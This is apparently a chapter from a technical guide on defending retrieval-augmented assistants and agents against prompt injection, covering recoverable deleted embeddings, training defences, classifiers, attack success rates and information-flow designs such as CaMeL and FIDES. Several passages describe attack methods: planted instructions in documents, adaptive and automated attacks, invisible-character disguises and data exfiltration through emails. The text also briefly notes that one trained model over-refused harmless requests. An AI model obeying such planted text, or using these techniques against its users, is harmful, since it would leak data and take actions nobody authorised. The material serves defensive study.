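where *δ* is the time the permission system takes to register the change and *g* is the time between the check and the display of the answer. Both can be a few seconds. However, if the system reads a user's groups from a login token that is valid for an hour, removing someone from a group can take an hour to have any effect.

This second check uses the same list of passages as the conversation check. It would also have caught Eve's deleted sales report, because the passage the false figures came from no longer existed. It can't help with an answer that someone has already read or copied.

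### Deleted embeddings that stay on disk

A deleted document's embedding may remain in the index file even after searches stop returning the document. Many vector databases use a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) index, a graph that links each embedding to its near neighbours. A search follows these links towards the query. Removing an embedding would break some of these paths, so databases usually mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results.

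*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested what remains after such a soft deletion. The researchers stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts in each of ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate, then deleted 500. ChromaDB no longer returned the deleted entries, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings almost unchanged from its index file. The HNSW index they used in FAISS has no delete function. They could not extract embeddings from Weaviate's files, but its storage grew after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings were still there but does not prove it.

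The attacker in this study needs access to the raw files, for example through a stolen backup or a dishonest administrator, and can then use a model to turn the embeddings back into text. For the deleted Wikipedia texts, the reconstructions scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Some of that overlap is chance, since embeddings with so much added noise that nothing of the original remained still scored about 0.073, presumably because any two fluent English texts share some words. The researchers also recovered the correct surname from 49.9% of the invented patient records, while 200 random embeddings produced no correct surname.

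Rebuilding the index without the deleted entries removes them from the current file, but not from older copies. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose key rotation, which encrypts the deleted embeddings and then destroys the key. Key rotation took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, compared with 2.25 seconds for a rebuild. The reconstruction score fell from 0.207 to 0.000.

In their comparison, the researchers credit the rebuild with no protection because they assume that the attacker copied the file beforehand. But they acknowledge that embeddings copied before a key rotation also remain readable, so an early copy defeats both methods. To protect backups, an operator would have to encrypt the embeddings before making the backup and keep the keys elsewhere. Deleting a key with an ordinary command in the SQLite database can also leave it recoverable on disk. The encrypted embeddings stay in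 the graph, where they lowered the share of correct search results to 90.4% in the test. Key rotation is therefore best used as a fast first step, followed by a rebuild.

The evidence is weakest for real medical text. On intensive-care notes, reconstruction scored only 0.009 even without a defence. Liu and colleagues point out that a low score after the defence would therefore not show that the defence was strong, because the attack was already weak. The embeddings were still on disk, and a better attack may come later. Chakraborttii and colleagues raised the score to 0.232 by training the model further on medical text and changing how it searched for wording, though only on the records they kept for that test. An operator who has to prove that a patient's data is gone should therefore check the files and backups for the embedding itself, since a failed reconstruction does not prove deletion.

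## Teaching models to treat retrieved text as data

Permission checks, cache keys and deletions control which text reaches the model. Eve's sales report passes all of them because Bob is allowed to read it and the file is current, so the model receives a passage that contains an instruction. Designers should therefore mark retrieved text as data with no authority and train the model to respect the mark.

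### Why a database can keep orders and data apart

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Suppose a travel website takes the country a visitor types and pastes it into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. The database interprets the finished command as a whole, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a country can change what the command does.

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The application sends a command with a gap for the visitor's text, roughly "find the rate where the country equals ...". The database parses this command before it reads the visitor's text, so the text can't change the command's structure. The database then compares the text with its list of countries, and a visitor who typed SQL gets no result because no country has that name.

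A language model has no stage at which the structure becomes fixed. At each step it computes

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,x_2,\dots,x_t),$$

the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. The formula has no place for who wrote which token. Developers do add markers to show where the user's request ends and a document begins, but these are tokens too, and the model only has learned habits about them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and advises buyers to beware of products that claim to stop it.

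The two systems also use data differently. In a parameterised query, the visitor's text affects the result only in the way the programmer chose. An assistant is useful because a retrieved passage can affect its answer in ways nobody specified beforehand, for example by showing that the question rests on a mistake. Training therefore has to teach the model to judge how legitimate each kind of influence is, rather than simply to ignore the data.

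### Marking the retrieved text

The simplest defence changes only the text the model receives. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the retrieved text, and the operator instructs the model to obey nothing between the markers. Marking inserts a special character throughout the passage, for instance in place of every space, so that the handbook's line on Norway becomes "Norway:^700^kroner". Encoding rewrites the passage in a scheme such as Base64, which represents any text with 64 plain characters, and the model has to decode it as it reads.

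Delimiting is the weakest method because an attacker who learns the closing delimiter can copy it into a document, so that the text after it appears to be outside the data. Using a new random delimiter for each request makes this much harder. Marking has no single boundary to forge because every line contains a sign of its origin.

In tests on GPT models of the time, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary summaries and answers. Encoding gave the strongest protection, but GPT-3.5 made too many mistakes when reading encoded text, so encoding suits only more capable models. It also lengthens each passage, which makes the context much longer when the system retrieves 20 of them.

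The planted instructions in those tests were fixed in advance. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested spotlighting on emails, along with other published defences. SecurityBrief UK reported that these defences significantly reduced the success of basic attacks but were less effective against adaptive ones, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence.

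### Training on separate fields

A model that never saw the markers in training must rely on the operator's explanation of them. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) address this in *StruQ*, short for structured queries. Reserved tokens introduce separate input fields for the instruction and the data. A filter deletes those tokens from retrieved text, so an attacker can't start a new instruction field. This filter is the part of the design most like a parameterised query, because ordinary code enforces it.

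The rest of the defence is training on examples, some of which have an extra instruction planted in the data field. The target output for these examples answers only the request in the instruction field. In tests on tasks from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions, the planted text ordered the model to print a certain word. Hand-written attacks almost never worked. But GCG, an automated method that uses the model's internal calculations to search for an effective string of tokens, succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97% without the defence.

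*SecAlign*, a follow-up by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), also shows the model what not to write. Each training example has an input *x* with a planted instruction, a good answer $y_w$ that responds to the user, and a bad answer $y_l$ that obeys the planted text. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

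where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, each compared with the original model. StruQ's training only raises the probability of the good answer.

The difference matters most against optimised attacks, which succeeded less than 15% of the time on all five models trained with SecAlign. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SecAlign also left the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, about the same, while StruQ lowered it by 4.5%.

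These models are small, and the planted instruction was easy to recognise because it was unrelated to the user's task. A model that learned only to ignore off-topic text would do well on this test but could still obey Eve's line about precedence.

### A ranking of instructions

A commercial assistant needs more than two fields because it takes instructions from both an operator and a user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes ranking the operator's instructions first, then the user's, and text from tools and web pages last. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones, and otherwise behave as if it were absent.

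The researchers generated conflicting instructions and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without them. For web pages and tool results, they simplified the rule by treating every instruction as one to ignore. This avoids judging each case, but users sometimes want the model to follow steps in a document, which is the tutorial objection from the Copilot attacks.

The trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was up to 63% better at resisting attempts to extract the operator's instructions. It was also more than 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model break its rules, even though its training included none. However, it sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. OpenAI has continued with the approach, and its current models score almost perfectly on OpenAI's own tests of it.

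Ranking instructions has no effect on text that contains no instructions. Eve could replace her line about precedence with a false statement that Alice's report had been withdrawn. The model should take a real withdrawal into account, and rules about which instructions to obey don't help it recognize that this one is invented.

### A separate representation for data

StruQ and the instruction hierarchy mark where data begins, but the word "send" enters the model as the same list of numbers in an order and in a quotation. *ASIDE*, by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), changes that. The model takes the embedding of each data token, splits its numbers into pairs, and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

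$$(a,\,b)\;\mapsto\;(-b,\,a).$$

A rotated embedding keeps its length and is at right angles to the original, because $a\cdot(-b)+b\cdot a=0$ for every pair of coordinates $(a,b)$. Each token's embedding therefore indicates whether the token belongs to the data, even in the middle of a long passage. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs training to adapt to it.

An attacker can't undo the rotation from inside a document, because the software applies it according to where the text came from. This makes the rotation a better label than a marker, but later layers of the model still combine data tokens with instruction tokens, and nothing in the design stops an instruction in the rotated text from influencing the output.

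SEP measures how well a model separates instructions from data, using 9,160 tests. Each test places the same small extra task once in the instructions and once in the data. The score is the share of cases in which the model ignores the task in the data, counting only those where it carried out the task in the instructions. That condition keeps a model from scoring well just because it can't do the task. ASIDE raised the score considerably and lowered the success of attacks on injection benchmarks, without training on attacks or loss of usefulness. The method requires access to the model's inner workings, so a company that rents its model from a provider can't add it.

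### Screening passages before the model reads them

A company in that position can still put a classifier in front of the model. Microsoft's Prompt Shields takes the user's prompt and the retrieved documents as separate inputs and returns a result for each, so the application can drop a suspicious passage before assembling the context. Google says Gemini uses a similar classifier, along with security reminders to the model and requests for the user's confirmation.

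False alarms multiply with the number of passages. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and the system retrieves 20 per query, the share of queries with at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%.$$

Dropping one passage of 20 does little harm if the others cover the same ground, but refusing the whole query each time would make the assistant very irritating to use. The harm is greater for agents, as PIGuard's effect on GPT-4o in the AgentDyn tests showed.

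Missed attacks are harder to count. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detection systems, including Prompt Shields, using known attacks disguised with invisible characters and small changes of wording. Some of these disguises evaded detection up to 100% of the time. David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to reword an order. A classifier can catch some reworded attacks because it is a learned model rather than a list, but it still has to recognise an attack by its appearance, which the attacker controls.

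### What happened when the attackers adapted

Nearly all the results so far come from researchers who tested their own defences, often against attacks that predated those defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere instead built attacks for each of 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, including spotlighting, StruQ, a later version of SecAlign, and the PIGuard and ProtectAI detectors.

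In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. Some versions improved the text using the model's gradients, some used reinforcement learning, and some used another language model to rewrite the most promising attempts. The researchers also ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

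The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The human attackers did even better than the programs and defeated every defence in the competition. Meta SecAlign's 9% in AgentDyn came from a stock attack, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

Few criminals have 500 helpers, but an attacker can practise away from the victim's system. Many companies' assistants run on the same few commercial models, so an outsider can buy access to one, copy the likely set-up, refine an attack there and send the company only the finished version in a single email. A defence that the company built itself and never published would make this harder, because the outsider would have to guess how it works.

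The large AI companies have responded by training models against adaptive attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated system to write effective injections and trained Gemini to carry out the user's request despite them, with no significant loss on normal tasks. It tested the models with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which drops failed attempts and builds on promising ones. According to SecurityWeek, TAP's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% with Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% with Gemini 2.5. This is a real improvement, but an email assistant is still far from safe when about half of such attacks succeed.

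### Success rates in 2026

Rates have fallen much further since. Many of the recent figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in prompt injection against AI agents and turns the best attacks into a benchmark. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such contest in a paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI institutes.

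| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Same | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Same | 1 | 2.09% |
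| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Same | 15 | 8.5% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which also covered the adaptive coding test of Opus 4.8. The Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 appear in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the remaining two figures.

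A model's resistance to attack depends as much on the task as on the model. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the same attack usually succeeded eventually when the model operated a computer through its screen. In coding, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, a newer model. The newer model is unlikely to be weaker, so the attacker was probably stronger or the environment less restricted. Designers therefore can't assume that a figure for coding applies to a document assistant.

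The Gray Swan benchmark also replays a curated set of attacks, so GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% measures resistance to attacks that people wrote in earlier contests. An attacker who spent a month targeting Astra might succeed more often. A similar doubt applies to OpenAI's internal test, in which Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Those attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also trains its models against. OpenAI has since released a successor to Astra, covered in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

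Anthropic's best result is for browser agents, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, that result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence, because $(1-0.023)^{129}\approx 0.05$.

The evidence on Google's latest models is more limited. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, states that the company's benchmark of office tasks is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests that the model is very resistant, and that a test built around different work can find failures that other tests miss.

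### How small chances add up

An attacker who can send one email can send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker's chance of at least one success first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt.

Real attempts aren't independent, as the Opus 4.5 figures show. With *p* = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts, not far above the measured 33.6%. After 100 it predicts 99%, and the benchmark found 63%. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Imagine 100 scenarios, one of which always fails while the other 99 never do. The average rate is 1%, and it is still 1% after a hundred attempts. More generally, if scenario *i* has its own rate $p_i$ and the average over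 *m* scenarios is $\bar p$, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^n\bigr]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n,$$

with equality for *n* above 1 only if all the rates are the same. The simple formula then overstates the risk of repetition. It can also understate it, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failure.

This also explains why *The Attacker Moves Second* reported attack success rates above 90% while system cards a few months later reported single-digit rates. The paper measured whether a long search eventually succeeded, and many of the later figures are for one attempt or 15. The newer models are clearly better, but a success rate per attempt isn't directly comparable to a success rate per determined attacker.

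For a designer, the useful calculation runs backwards. Suppose a company's mail assistant will read 1,000 hostile emails in a year, and the company accepts a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, each one may succeed with a probability of at most

$$1-0.99^{1/1000}\approx 0.001\%.$$

Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's internal test is 0.21%, about 200 times as high as one in 100,000. A less ambitious company could accept more risk, and most hostile emails are far cruder than GPT-Red's attacks, but no published test comes close to establishing a rate that low.

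An operator can at least make the attempts harder. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attack, so a burst of failed tool calls may reveal an attack in progress if the system logs the failures and someone reviews the logs. An attacker who has already refined the attack elsewhere won't produce that burst of failures.

Marking and training are still worthwhile because they take few resources and defeat most of the attacks a company will meet. They make a planted instruction less likely to succeed, but they don't limit what it can do if it succeeds. If one success would be intolerable, for example because the assistant can send the company's contracts to any address, code outside the model has to set that limit.

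## Restricting by design what retrieved text can influence

Designers limit the influence of retrieved text by assuming that any model that reads it may follow instructions in it, and by using ordinary code to decide what that model's output can affect. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply this principle strictly, requiring that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers a rule of thumb for finding such actions: anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an attacker's injection.

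Restricting what retrieved text can influence makes a system less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so their designs give up some tasks to make others safe.

### One model plans and another reads

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives retrieved text. A quarantined model processes the retrieved text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes data between them.

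Suppose Bob asks his assistant to find the price in a supplier's email and send it to Alice:

1. The privileged model asks the orchestrator to fetch the email. The orchestrator stores the text under the name EMAIL and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the price in EMAIL. The quarantined model reads the text and returns a price, which the orchestrator stores as PRICE.
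3. The privileged model orders a message to Alice containing PRICE. The orchestrator fills in the actual value as it sends the message.

If the email also contains an instruction to send Bob's contracts to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. It could still return a wrong price, or a paragraph meant to mislead Alice's assistant. The orchestrator can rule out the paragraph by accepting only a number, but it can't verify that the number is right.

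### Patterns for retrieval

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including this one. Their simplest, in which a model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, can't answer questions from documents. The other five can all play a part in retrieval:

| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious passage can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
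| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a short result in a fixed format | The result for its own document |
| Dual model | The planning model handles retrieved text only by name | The values behind the names |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before the system reads any data | The values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before a model writes the answer | The answer, since this pattern guards against malicious users |

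Their example of an assistant that screens job applications shows how the choice depends on the task. If one model reads all the CVs together, a candidate can hide an instruction to reject everyone who worked for a certain company. Ranking the CVs by similarity alone avoids this, because no language model reads them. But if a model then summarises the best matches, a candidate can copy phrases from the job advertisement to be included and then manipulate the summary.

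Map-reduce gives each CV to a separate model, which returns only fields such as years of experience. A dishonest candidate can inflate their own result, as they could by lying on the CV, but can't change anyone else's. For the summary, a privileged model can write a template such as "Candidate A has [number] more years of experience than Candidate B", and a program fills in the numbers.

Reading documents separately also has a drawback for question answering. If one page of the finance handbook cancels a rate on another, no model receives both pages, so the rule for combining the results has to handle the conflict.

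### Labels for trust and secrecy

The patterns fix which model sees what. Information flow control adds a label to every piece of data and checks the labels before each action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts, a level of trust *t* and a set *R* of people who may read the data. When the system combines two texts, the result gets the label

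$$(t_1,R_1)\sqcup(t_2,R_2)=\bigl(\text{the lower of }t_1\text{ and }t_2,\;\;R_1\cap R_2\bigr).$$

Anything derived from an untrusted text is therefore untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result.

Suppose Bob asks the system to compare hotel prices on a public web page with the budget in a confidential memo about a new Oslo office. Only Bob and Carol, the finance director, may read the memo.

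| Text | Trust | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Memo | Trusted | Bob, Carol |
| Comparison | Untrusted | Bob, Carol |

The policy needs two conditions. A consequential action, one that changes something, must come from a trusted context. A message must either come from a trusted context or go only to people who may read its contents, which is how Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, combine the conditions in their tests. If a single model has read both texts, code would decide as follows:

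| Proposed action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show the comparison to Bob | Allow | Bob may read both sources |
| Email it to Carol | Allow | Carol may read both sources |
| Email it to Alice | Refuse | Alice may not read the memo, and the context is untrusted |
| Open a web address that contains the budget | Refuse | The owner of the website may not read the memo |
| Book the cheapest hotel | Refuse | An untrusted page influenced the choice |

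The code makes these decisions without checking for an injection, so rewording the web page doesn't help an attacker. But it also blocks the booking when the page contains no injection.

If the assistant had read only the memo, it could have sent the contents to Alice at Bob's request, because the policy treats a disclosure from a trusted context as Bob's own decision. Security researchers call this robust declassification, meaning that data can become less secret but an attacker can't cause the change.

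Labels also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex is permitted to read its output, so it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex.

### CaMeL: a program written in advance

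CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the steps, which for Bob's comparison would go like this:

1. The privileged model reads only Bob's request and writes a program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program fetches the page and the memo, extracts a price and a budget, and compares them.
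2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from a text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer with a tag, so that it can track where the value came from and where it may go.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, itself a short Python function, on the tagged values.

An instruction on the web page can't add a step to the program, because the program exists before the interpreter fetches the page. For the same reason, CaMeL failed on the AgentDyn tasks. *CaMeLoT* keeps the architecture and adds checks on the plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call.

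*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows a small gap in CaMeL's tracking, in which a value doesn't get the label it should when the program skips a branch. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the memo mentions a merger. If the memo doesn't, the variable stays "no" and carries no label from the memo, even though its value reveals that there was no mention. This leaks one bit of information, which most information flow systems tolerate. The attacker can't add tests to extract more because they don't write the program.

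Teams of agents are more exposed to injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which one agent reads an injection stored in a database and passes it on, and the planning model of an email agent receives it as part of an ordinary request. Separating the models inside each agent isn't enough if a message from another agent counts as trusted, so the label marking text as untrusted has to stay attached when agents pass that text on.

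### FIDES: deciding step by step

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to allow more flexible plans. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time and can react to some of what it finds. Each result arrives with a label. If that label is stricter than the label of the model's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the name. The model can then do three things with it:

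- pass the variable to another tool unread
- have a quarantined model answer a question about it, with the answer going into a new variable
- inspect the contents, which gives the whole context the stricter label and so restricts later actions

FIDES labels an action and its inputs separately. For a message, the policy can require a trusted decision to send it and a trusted recipient, while letting the text come from an untrusted page. This is useful, but risky if the text also draws on a secret. If Bob had asked for the hotel comparison to be sent to Alice, the decision and the recipient would both be trusted, and a policy that accepts either condition would allow the message. An instruction on the web page could then make the quarantined model copy more of the memo into the message than Bob intended. Requiring both conditions would prevent this, but Alice would get no message.

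The design can also limit how much information the quarantined model's answer contains. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The planning model needs only a yes or no, and software can restrict the quarantined model's output to those two values. A single bit is too small to hold an instruction, so a policy may allow the system to act on it. An attacker can still control the answer and so cause a meeting to appear in the calendar. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

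They prove that their way of tracking labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two states of the stored data that look identical to the attacker, written $d_1=_{L}d_2$, and let *g* be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Then

$$d_1=_{L}d_2\;\Rightarrow\;g(d_1)=_{L}g(d_2).$$

In other words, the same steps never copy a secret to a place the attacker can see. The property holds *g* fixed, so it doesn't cover what the attacker learns from the choice of steps. If the agent writes to the legal department only when a memo mentions a merger, anyone who notices the email can guess that the memo mentions one. The guarantee also doesn't cover the timing of the agent's actions.

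### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, set in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. With GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, AgentDojo scored three attacks as successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and counted none.

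That zero depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, which is information no operator has. The result confirms that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that an operator would label the fields correctly.

The checks also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

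| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Some of this loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

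An agent can also succeed at a task for a bad reason. In one task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, so the agent judged by the amounts alone, decided that a large transaction was suspicious, and changed the password. This broke no rule, because the agent had read only trusted data.

The quarantined model takes extra turns as well, which means more tokens and slower answers. Costa and colleagues had not optimised FIDES for speed.

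### Asking a person, and how often

Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier designs reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they object to this comparison because it lets the unprotected agent act freely, whereas real products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve consequential actions. They therefore count how many approvals each agent needs. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 on average over all the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8, with similar completion rates.

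Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model which labels and policies apply, so it can avoid plans the checks would block. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, no attack succeeded against Prudentia and it never had to ask for approval, while attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6–61.1% of cases. However, the user tasks in WASP only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never needed to read the untrusted text.

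Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email has also approved whatever follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues did not add a similar shortcut for releasing confidential data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

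Limiting confirmation requests matters because people stop reading them when they see too many. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, but their experiment doesn't measure it because they assume that the user approves every legitimate request and stops every malicious one. Even an attentive user can miss an attack. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant hides stolen data in an email using invisible characters. They also point out that a draft is much harder to check over a voice interface than on a desktop.

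An approval request should therefore show facts that the attacker can't alter. "Send this email?" gives Bob little to go on. He could decide if the request showed that the email contains text from the Oslo memo, that Alice isn't one of the memo's permitted readers, and that a public web page influenced the wording. The software can write all of this from the labels.

In August 2025, France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI and its German counterpart, the BSI, published a joint paper on zero trust, an approach in which no user or component counts as safe by default (Privacy Daily, *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design*, 2025). The agencies advise operators to limit the system's access rights, make its decision-making transparent and keep critical decisions under human supervision, according to ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026).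 Labels help with all three, particularly if "critical" covers few enough decisions that people still think about each one. In a separate guide covered by The Decoder, the BSI warns that "there is no single bullet proof solution" for attacks hidden in content.

### Too many labels, or too few

A model mixes everything in its context, so it is safest to assume that every passage influenced every word of the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of label explosion, in which all data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Retrieval makes this likely. If one passage in ten comes from an untrusted source and the system retrieves 20 per query, about 88% of contexts contain at least one untrusted passage, assuming the sources are independent. The set of permitted readers also shrinks, because it includes only people who may read all 20 passages.

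FIDES hides untrusted passages in variables to keep them out of the planning model's context. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that finds a smaller set of texts that leads to a similar response, then regenerates the response from those texts alone, so that it needs only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing strict labels with estimates of how much each source contributed, which would block less legitimate work but make the protection probabilistic instead of guaranteed. It also suggests narrower labels for signed text from a known author, which fits well with an admission gate that already checks signatures.

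Microsoft has begun to offer these controls to developers. It added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026, and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool also has experimental support. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents publicly. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the software then treats its context as private and blocks the public comment.

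The same article lists a serious weakness in the framework, which treats results from unlabeled tools as trusted and public. One unlabeled mail connector would therefore let an injection through every check. Unlabeled results should instead be untrusted and private by default. Microsoft is considering the first of these two changes.

Labels can also mark too much text as trusted, even when they are copied correctly. GitHub's server for agents labels files from private repositories as trusted. On a company drive, the same rule would label Eve's false sales report as trusted because she is an employee.

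Other recent designs use finer labels or looser restrictions. SPIDES, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews, labels the parts of a web page separately and checks the labels before the agent clicks or types. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model that has read untrusted text keep using tools, as long as the labels permit each call. A quarantined model could then run a harmless follow-up search by itself, but security would depend entirely on the labels, because the model would no longer be barred from using tools.

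### Keeping the question from the model that answers

A public chatbot often has the opposite problem. The company has checked its documents, but anyone can type a question, and a customer might talk the chatbot into promising a discount. Cherubin and Paverd (2025), in *Highlight &amp; Summarize*, protect against such users by dividing the work:

1. A highlighter, usually a language model, reads the question and the retrieved documents and selects relevant passages.
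2. Ordinary code checks that each passage is an exact, unbroken extract with a minimum number of words, and that no two extracts overlap.
3. A second model, the summariser, sees only these extracts. It guesses what question they answer and writes the reply.

Cherubin and Paverd tried 1,028 known attack prompts designed to make a model send an email. An ordinary retrieval-augmented system called the email tool in 81% of cases. The highlighter called it in 93% of cases when it had access to the tool, but the complete system never did.

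Those prompts were written before the design existed, so the researchers also considered an attacker who knows how it works. This attacker could ask the highlighter to pick single words from a reimbursement policy that together form the sentence "You won a 10-dollar voucher". Requiring each selection to be at least five words long prevents this, unless the policy contains suitable phrases.

They support this with a counting argument. Suppose an attacker controls an output if some input produces it with probability at least β. One input can do this for at most 1/β outputs, so for a set *P* of possible inputs,

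$$\text{number of controllable outputs}\;\le\;\frac{|P|}{\beta}.$$

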